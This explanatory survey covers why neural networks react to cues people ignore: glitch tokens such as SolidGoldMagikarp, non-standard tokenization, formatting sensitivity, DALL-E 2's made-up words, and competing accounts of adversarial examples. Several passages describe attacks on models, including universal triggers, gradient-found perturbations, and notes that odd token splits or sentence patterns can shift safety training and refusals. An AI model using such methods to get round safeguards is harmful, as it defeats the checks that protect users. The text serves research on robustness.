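In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported a set of such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3. They had been clustering token embeddings and began to look at the tokens closest to the centre of all 50,257 because these kept appearing in the results (described in their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, 2023). One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the front. When people asked a model to repeat one of these tokens, it might produce a different word, avoid the question or insult the user. When one reader asked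 ChatGPT what a certain token was and then asked it to repeat the question, it answered "What is?", as if the token were missing from the prompt.

Commenters on the *SolidGoldMagikarp* post traced several of the strings to the usernames of people on a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per comment. Some had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The likely explanation is that their names were frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, and that developers later removed those comments from the training data because they contained little but numbers. OpenAI has not confirmed this. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer seemed to show the behaviour, though Rumbelow and Watkins could still produce it in other OpenAI models.

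Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a systematic search for tokens that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data. The data changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in a training text. If the developers also apply weight decay, a routine step that shrinks parameters slightly at each update, the embedding of an unused token drifts towards zero. An unusually short embedding vector therefore suggests that the model had little or no training on that token.

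Some models use the same table of vectors for input and output, and for these Land and Bartolo relied on a different sign. At the output, training lowers the score of every token that is never the right answer, which pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the output vectors $e_i$ of a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused, and measured how far each token's vector was from that average in cosine distance:

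$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} e_i, \qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A token with a small $d_i$ is suspect. They took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and asked the model to repeat each token. If the model gave the token a probability below 1%, they counted it as confirmed. As a check, they tested almost the whole vocabulary of one open model, OLMo, and confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens. Testing only the top 2% confirmed 175, so the shortcut missed 16.

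Every model they searched had such tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. They confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000. The clearest cause was a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it had 200 confirmed tokens, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2 model they tested. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same data for the tokenizer and the model, had only 10. In StarCoder2, a single file of solutions to a word game was enough to create several tokens from Swiss German dialect names.

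Byte-pair encoding also keeps fragments in the vocabulary after merging them into longer tokens. In the toy vocabulary, every "es" on the list ends up inside "est·" or "newest·", so the token "es" never appears when the tokenizer splits those four words. Similarly, GPT-2's vocabulary has " TheNitrome" because it was a step towards the username " TheNitromeFan".

Land and Bartolo could test closed models only by asking them to repeat strings. Many of the tokens they suspected caused errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o's new tokenizer also had under-trained tokens, including some that seemed to come from Chinese advertisements. The candidates that caused errors in Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. A later reviewer of the *SolidGoldMagikarp* post believed that developers had mostly or entirely removed the original effect. That is plausible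 for the famous strings, but every new vocabulary can introduce others. Land and Bartolo's results cover models only up to 2024, so they can't show how common such tokens are in the newest ones.

### The same text split in unusual ways

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. The toy vocabulary could also represent "low" as "lo", "w" and "·", or as single characters. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Someone who runs the model directly can bypass the tokenizer and supply a different split, which changes the tokens but not the text.

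In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained to follow instructions on 20 English benchmarks, with the text split into tokens in non-standard ways. The models kept most of their performance, even though they had been trained only on the standard splits.

| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
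| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Unusual splits improved accuracy on some tasks. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. The standard split doesn't give the model a word's spelling, so the model has to learn which letters each token contains.

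Given unusual splits, base models, which have learned only to predict text, wrote answers that were very hard to read and full of garbled words such as "haviin". Some answers still showed some understanding of the question. Zheng and colleagues argue that both base and instruction-tuned models understand the input but treat it as full of spelling mistakes. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the supposed mistakes. Instruction tuning separates the user's message from the reply and teaches the model to reply fluently whatever the message looks like.

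The good results for English don't hold in every language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its performance, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance tended to drop more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when the test used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the standard one, so longer inputs don't explain most of it. Extra training on varied splits raised accuracy, but the relative drop for Qwen3-8B stayed at about 9%.

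Both papers tested models on ordinary tasks such as answering questions, but an unusual split can also change how a model's safety training affects its response to a text.

### Sensitivity to formatting

Changing a prompt's layout also changes its tokens, and unlike an unusual split, anyone can do it by typing. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts that included a few solved examples and varied their formatting without changing their meaning. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so comparing models on a single format may partly measure which model the format favours.

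The 76-point gap is the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, and it comes from a 2023 model. The effects in more recent tests of token boundaries are much smaller, including the average loss of 11.4% for Qwen3-8B in 2026, but those tests didn't change the visible format, so they don't show how far sensitivity to formatting has declined. Tokens may also be only part of the cause, because a layout makes a prompt resemble some kinds of training text more than others, as the irrelevant templates in Webson and Pavlick's experiments may have done.

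### The DALL-E 2 vocabulary dispute

Word pieces may also explain why DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, seemed to have a vocabulary of its own. Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds, and that another nonsense string sometimes produced bugs. When they put the word "eating" between the two, they got pictures of birds eating bugs.

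Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a less mysterious explanation. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" resembles the Latin names of bird families such as Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers), which begin with the same three letters as the two halves of "Apoploe". DALL-E 2 splits its prompts into word pieces, and pieces that often occur in bird names could be enough to suggest a bird. Millière deliberately invented similar words by combining parts of words from several languages. These hybrids meant nothing to human readers but consistently produced pictures of a particular subject. Made-up words that merely resembled the names used in some field also worked, though less precisely.

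Millière's account explains more of the evidence than a secret vocabulary does. He could choose a subject first and then make up a word for it, which nobody could do if the pairings were arbitrary. His account also fits the fact that the second phrase works only some of the time, since a loose resemblance would be unreliable. But it doesn't cover every unreadable string, because a search guided by gradients can find strings with no obvious resemblance to real words.

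A zoologist who had to guess what "Apoploe vesrreaitais" meant might well say a bird, which is what the image generator draws. Most readers would dismiss the phrase as nonsense, but the generator has to produce a picture of something.

### How much of the gap comes from tokens

Tokens cannot be the main source of the gap between people and networks, because networks that don't use tokens show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so that classifiers that take in pixels mislabelled them. Feather and colleagues used networks that take in images or sound to generate metamers that people could not recognise.

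Removing the tokenizer would not solve every problem described here either. A language model that worked on single characters would have no unusual splits and far fewer neglected vocabulary entries, but it would still receive different numbers for a Latin and a Cyrillic "a", because computers store the two letters differently. Normalisation removes most of this difference. Neither removing the tokenizer nor normalising the text would help with the transparent bag of popcorn or the irrelevant instructions in the earlier experiments, where the model received ordinary text.

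Zheng and colleagues conclude that models depend less on their tokenizers than researchers had believed, and their results support this for English. If a model keeps around 90% of its performance when its usual tokens are split into smaller pieces, it must be recovering the words from those pieces. The tokenizer probably accounts for more of the gap between human and model understanding in languages that it splits into many fragments, and it accounts for the most with strings that almost never appeared in the model's training data.

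## Why networks rely on cues that people do not use

Training adjusts an image classifier until it gives the right labels, and the classifier can use any pattern in the pixels that helps. A faint texture that people never notice may predict "dog" as reliably as a tail does, and ordinary training does not favour the tail. Some explanations of adversarial examples appeal to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Two others concern what a network learns. The first is that the data contain useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse. The second is that the network may store so many features in so little space that they interfere with each other.

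### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to classify ordinary images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. For a choice between two classes, let the label $y$ be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

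$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\bigr] \ge \rho .$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to have the right sign after an attacker makes the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, such as all changes below a certain size. For some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma .$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second test.

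Suppose a feature for ear shape has an average $y \cdot f(x)$ of 0.8, and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. The average is then still at least 0.7, so the feature still points to the right animal. A second feature adds up tiny brightness differences across all 3,072 pixel values of a small image, and averages 0.6. By shifting every value slightly in the worst direction, the attacker can lower this average by 1, to −0.4, so the feature now points to "cat" when the picture shows a dog. Both features help on ordinary images, so ordinary training uses both.

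Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features by building a training set in which only non-robust features could help predict the labels. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and randomly chose a new label for each. They then used the gradient of an ordinary trained network to alter each photograph slightly until the network gave it the new label, and used that label for the altered photograph in the training set. To a person, the result looks like normal photographs with mostly wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "ship".

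A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, got the label "frog". A network that learned from the visible content of these images would therefore misclassify real photographs, labeling every dog a frog. The new network still classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. The team repeated both versions on larger photographs of nine kinds of animal from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

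| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed-rule version, the new network could only have learned to recognise real dogs from the alterations that made the original network classify other pictures as dogs. Those alterations must therefore contain some of the same patterns as real photographs of dogs. The original network made these mistakes because it was responding to evidence that is usually reliable. The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, or how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy comes from non-robust features. A network that can learn to use a cue when no other is available may rely on it less when there are others.

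Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. For each training image, they changed an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically, much as Feather and colleagues later generated metamers. The new image should keep only the features that the adversarially trained network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new images classified 85.4% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest known attack of a fixed size, was 21.9%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 70.9% for an adversarially trained one. Changing the data alone therefore gave the network some of the resistance that adversarial training provides.

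This account may also explain why alterations made for one network often fool another. Networks trained on similar data probably learn some of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### Objections to the account

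In a 2019 discussion of these results in the online journal Distill, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and showed that a network could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, but reply that as long as useful non-robust features exist, networks will stay vulnerable unless training discourages their use. They also think Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, because his examples contained no useful features and did not transfer.

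*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls examples that don't directly exploit non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of learned parameters.

Gabriel Goh also pointed out in the Distill discussion that altering an image towards "frog" might add a little of what people would recognise as a frog, so that robust features leak into the relabelled images. He found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version. It is less of a concern with the fixed rule, where the visible content points to the wrong class.

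Goh also pointed out that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For example, adding a measure of ear shape to a meaningless quantity that is easy to change gives a feature that predicts the label and that an attacker can reverse, even though only the ear shape is informative. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this. But if all non-robust features were like this, the alterations would have changed only the meaningless part, and the new networks would have learned nothing from them.

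Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether these features are useful for more than predicting labels. They noted that a network can also learn to classify images by a meaningless mark that someone has added to them, so helping with labels is a low standard. A truly useful feature, they argued, should also help networks that train without labels. They tested three ways of training without labels: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two versions of the same image alike; masked image modelling, which has it fill in missing patches; and diffusion modelling, which teaches it to remove noise.

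Li and colleagues followed the 2019 procedure to create one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set by all four methods, including training with labels, and fitted a simple classifier to the networks' representations. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary images, and used the lowest ratio across the methods as the score. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same, although they transferred well between different designs trained with labels.

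These results weaken the idea that networks trained on labels have discovered something about dogs that people have missed, because a pattern that is informative about dogs in general should also help a network fill in missing parts of a dog. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts, cues that help with one training task and are of little use beyond it. The results don't contradict the relabelling experiment, which was about networks that learn from labels.

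In the same study, training on images with only robust features did not reliably produce robust networks. Under a strong attack, robust accuracy was 2.73% with masked image modelling and 0.23% with contrastive learning. If removing non-robust features from the data doesn't solve the problem, some of the vulnerability probably comes from how networks represent what they learn.

### When features share too little space

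A layer that computes 500 numbers can represent far more than 500 features if it gives them directions that partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping ones rarely occur together. But whenever one feature is active, it also slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this interference could make adversarial examples possible.

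For a small example, take a layer with only two numbers that has to represent three features, feathers, wheels and stripes. It assigns them these directions, each of length 1:

$$v_{\text{feathers}} = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad v_{\text{wheels}} = (-0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad v_{\text{stripes}} = (0,\ 1).$$

An image in which feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ gives the layer the value $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read off feature $j$, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction:

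$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Stripes have a dot product of 0.6 with feathers and 0.6 with wheels, while feathers and wheels have a dot product of −0.28 with each other. Suppose an image has none of these features, and someone changes it so that feathers, wheels or both have a strength of 0.1.

| Change to the image | Layer value $h$ | Feathers reading | Wheels reading | Stripes reading |
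|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers +0.1 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.100 | −0.028 | 0.060 |
| Wheels +0.1 | (−0.08, 0.06) | −0.028 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Both +0.1 | (0, 0.12) | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.120 |

With both changes, the strongest reading is for stripes, although nobody added any. The sideways parts of the two changes cancel, and the upward parts add up. Few ordinary photographs contain both feathers and wheels, so the network rarely makes this mistake.

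Networks can also learn to ignore weak readings, which removes most everyday interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain why this fails against an attacker. In a larger network, a hundred features might each have a dot product of 0.1 with stripes. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the stripes reading, but raising all hundred by 0.1 adds 1, as much as a fully striped image would. The attacker can do the same at the next layer, starting from readings that are already wrong. The change looks like noise to a person because it mixes many unrelated features.

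### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis first tested this in very small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. Such networks can store more features in the same space when the features are rarer, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks that had not been adversarially trained showed about twice as much interference between features.

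Researchers have no direct way to measure superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's numbers from a small set of active features. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 than on other versions, which suggests that the adversarially trained versions had less superposition. In another test, adversarial images activated about 351 features at the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for ordinary images.

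The ResNet18 results fit both accounts. If adversarial training teaches a network to drop non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues believe, the network has fewer features to store and will have less superposition as a side effect. Showing that superposition causes the vulnerability would require changing superposition directly in a full-sized network, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

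In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more exact predictions. They trained small networks to add up the evidence for several classes and name the class with the most. They could recalculate the correct answer after any change to the input, so they could be sure that a successful attack had changed only the network's answer and not the correct one. They calculated the best possible attack from the directions a network had learned and compared it with the attack a gradient search found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.97 when six classes shared two dimensions, and 0.92 when 90 classes shared 30. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

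They then trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, and narrowed the layer just before the labels. An attack that changed an image's label from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", in line with the overlaps between class directions. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects on other classes was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten.

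The lower figure matters more for ordinary classifiers, since many have more than enough dimensions for ten classes. Attacks still succeeded on the network with ten dimensions, and overlap between class directions explained little about those attacks. Features in earlier layers could still have interfered with each other, but the main experiments covered only the last step. Even without a narrow layer, strong weight decay made a network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

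### Where the two accounts disagree

The main disagreement is about what makes a cue fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragility comes from the pattern itself, because a sum of tiny brightness differences is easy to reverse however a network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label.

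A network with enough room to store every feature separately would be a good test of the two accounts. Under the superposition account, it should be much harder to attack even if it uses all the same cues. Under the non-robust feature account, it should remain vulnerable for as long as it uses patterns that small changes can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues' experiments on small networks don't show which account is right, because their data contained no deceptive patterns, and every input value was real evidence for a class. The experiments show that interference can cause adversarial examples when non-robust features are absent, and the relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features exist in photographs.

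The accounts also differ on when an attack should transfer from one network to another. If transfer depends on shared cues, networks that learn the same cues should have the same weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues instead predict transfer only when networks arrange their features similarly. In their small networks, attacks transferred between separately trained copies only 5% of the time when features occurred independently, and 98% of the time when features strongly tended to occur together. All the copies were more than 95% accurate and had to use the same kind of evidence, so shared cues alone did not make attacks transfer. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between training methods, which fits either account because a different method could change both the cues and their arrangement.

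Ilyas and colleagues think the alterations to the relabelled images contain real cues for the new label. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain mixtures of other useful features that interfere with the target, and that a new network can learn from those mixtures. This is possible, but they did not test it experimentally. For now, non-robust features explain the result with relabelled images more directly, while superposition gives more exact predictions about the form of an attack. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

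### Shortcuts in language

Language models also pick up cues that predict the right answer in their training data but are not the reason it is right. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for sequences of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input in a dataset. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it does follow, triggers cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%.

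A trigger works on many different texts, whereas an alteration to a photograph is usually tailored to that photograph, so triggers are better evidence of how a model handles the task in general. Wallace and colleagues used their triggers to confirm that models were exploiting biases in the dataset, and found that triggers made for one model also worked on others. The models date from 2019, before developers trained chatbots to follow instructions, so the figures are weak evidence about today's systems.

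Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a subtler cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. If questions about geography usually have one pattern and questions about food another, a model can learn to associate each pattern with its topic. In their example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

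To test this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 sentences built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was neutral, stating only that two things were connected. They then tested the models with the trained sentence, with synonyms, with words that reversed its meaning, with random words of the same types and with a paraphrase. In a second round, they put the same facts into sentences patterned for a different topic. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest instruction-tuned model:

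| Wording | Pattern from the same topic | Pattern from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Reversed meaning | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model answered just as well when the words had the opposite meaning, but lost about half its accuracy when the pattern came from another topic. The smaller models also lost much of their accuracy, so size did not prevent the loss. The row for random words shows that a pattern is not enough. The nonsense question about Paris is a striking case, but most such sentences failed.

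The neutral wording also makes the drop between topics harder to interpret. A sentence stating only that Paris is connected with something doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country or a genre. The pattern was the best clue to the expected kind of answer, and a careful reader with the same training might have used it too. The result for reversed meanings is better evidence that the model was ignoring what the words meant.

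Shaib and colleagues then tested models they had not trained themselves. On a task that classifies the sentiment of tweets, rewording the instruction with synonyms gave the following results:

| Model | Same topic | Another topic |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Shaib and colleagues could not see which pattern each model associated with a topic, so they counted a pattern as belonging to the topic if the model answered correctly with the original wording. This method creates some of the gap itself, because a model that got an item wrong with one wording will often get it wrong again with synonyms, whatever the reason for the first mistake. They call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models had been trained on the data. They also didn't test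 reasoning models. In further tests, similar changes of pattern affected whether some models refused a request.

Readers can see a sentence pattern, but they don't take it as a reason to answer "France". The non-robust features of images seem stranger because people don't appear to notice them.

### Whether people respond to the same cues

Some of these cues may be parts of things that people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could change such a part without changing the rest of the animal. If this is right, people see the same cue as the network but rely on it much less.

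In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict the labels that machines give to adversarial images, including handwritten digits, altered objects and pictures resembling television static. People reliably agreed with the machine on every type, so Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a good guide to how machines classify images, even those designed to fool them.

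Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed this. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, based on superficial features such as colour and on the few answers available. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to nearly chance level. It was also low for images that several networks confidently labelled the same way.

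A person can match a strange picture to the best word on a short list without seeing what the network detects. Alterations that look like harmless noise are more informative because they give people little to reason about. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that altered photographs could influence people who saw them only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a Google and Google DeepMind study in *Nature Communications*, tested both brief and unlimited viewing.

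In the first experiment, 38 people glimpsed photographs and chose between two labels, the correct one and the target of the alteration. The alteration could change each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. For comparison, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which largely removed its effect on networks. People's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real alteration. But changes this large may have hidden useful parts of the picture. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people still mislabeled 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the comparison images.

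Three further experiments, with about 390 people each, used changes of 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. In one, participants saw two copies of a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck. The researchers had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. The visible content could not determine the answer, and people could no longer use the short list of labels to guess.

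People still chose the networks' favoured copy more often than chance. The average bias was about 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in each of the others, so people made that choice roughly 53 to 57 times in 100. The bias appeared for every target class tested and grew with the size of the change. Across images, it also tended to match the preferences of a network that the researchers had not used to make the changes. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are sensitive to the same complex regularities in natural images.

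The effect is consistent but small. The pictures were altered to fool several networks, which may make the changes more likely to affect people than changes made to fool one. Participants also had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. After such a change, a network may confidently relabel an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant and only slightly favours one copy when asked which is more like a clock. People seem to pick up part of the signal that misleads networks, but they give it so little weight that it affects their choice only when the visible content of the picture doesn't settle the question.

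## Why far more inputs count as a concept for a model than for a person

Nguyen and colleagues evolved images of static that a network confidently labelled as digits, and Feather and colleagues made noise images that a network represented much like a photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) investigated whether such images are rare accidents or most of what a network accepts as examples of a concept. They measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one concept. They concluded that this set is vastly larger than the set a person would accept, and that adversarial examples exist because it is so large.

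### Measuring a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For a concept $c$ and images made up of $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to $c$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so $D$ is 3,072.

Nobody can list the members of such a set, so the researchers drew samples. Each sample began as random noise, with every pixel value chosen independently. A program then followed the gradient to raise the network's probability for a class such as "cat", resetting any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. It stopped once the probability passed 0.9. The largest collections held a million samples.

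The researchers then estimated how many independent ways the samples varied, using a number called the participation ratio. Standard statistical software can find a set of perpendicular directions in the data and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each of them. The participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

For images with only three pixel values, it works out as follows:

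| Variance along the three directions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 9/3 = 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4/2 = 2 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 100/66 ≈ 1.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/1 = 1 |

In the third row the images vary in all three directions, but mostly in one, so the ratio is well below 3.

Salvatore and colleagues checked this with a second method, which compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The more dimensions the samples fill, the closer the two distances are to each other. The second distance is typically twice the first on a line, 1.41 times the first on a flat surface and 1.035 times in 20 dimensions. The method needs far more samples as the dimension rises, so it gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

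### The size of the gap

The first network they measured was a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% robust accuracy. Its samples had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same classes. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

They also tested CLIP, the caption-matching network, which has no fixed list of labels. For CLIP they counted an image as belonging to a caption if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings was at least 0.6. These are the participation ratios for all the ordinary networks they measured:

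| Network | Pixel values per image | Network's samples | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP gave the same result for a caption of random letters as for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and every sample looked like noise. The dimension is therefore weak evidence about CLIP's concept of a bedroom. It seems to depend on how easily pixel changes can move the image's embedding in any chosen direction, even one that matches no meaningful caption.

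Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If an image could vary in 10 independent ways, with 10 distinguishable settings for each, there would be $10^{10}$ possible images. If it could vary in 3,060 ways, there would be $10^{3060}$.

### Why a high-dimensional set is close to every image

A person at a random spot in a room is usually closer to a large sheet hung across it than to a string, and closer to the string than to a single bead. The sheet extends in two directions, so the person can be away from it only in the third, but they can be away from the bead in all three because it has no extent.

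Salvatore and colleagues made this precise with a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with $d$ dimensions. Its centre is a random image, and the question is how far another random image lies from it. In each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the squared gap averages 1/6, which is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance is

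$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{distance}^2\bigr] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Bigl\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Bigr\}^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With $D = 3{,}072$, the first term is about 509 for $d = 20$, 12 for $d = 3{,}000$ and 2 for $d = 3{,}060$. Two random images have an average squared distance of 512, so a 20-dimensional set is about as far from a random image as another random image is.

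The second term covers images that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions in which it extends. In the simulations, the radii ranged from 6 to 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. The term is zero up to about 2,230 dimensions and adds about 9 at 3,000, for a total of roughly 21. That total is too low because the term treats the ellipsoid as a ball. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives about 11, but Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. A direct calculation of the nearest point on the ellipsoid also gives close to 50. The squared distance still falls by a factor of ten, from about 500 to about 50.

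That isn't close enough for a typical attack. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which allows a squared distance of at most 3. The toy model shows that distance shrinks as dimension rises, but not that real networks are fragile, so the researchers also measured how far the noise had to move in real networks. The squared distance was about 600 for the perceptual manifolds with the fewest dimensions and approached zero for those with the most.

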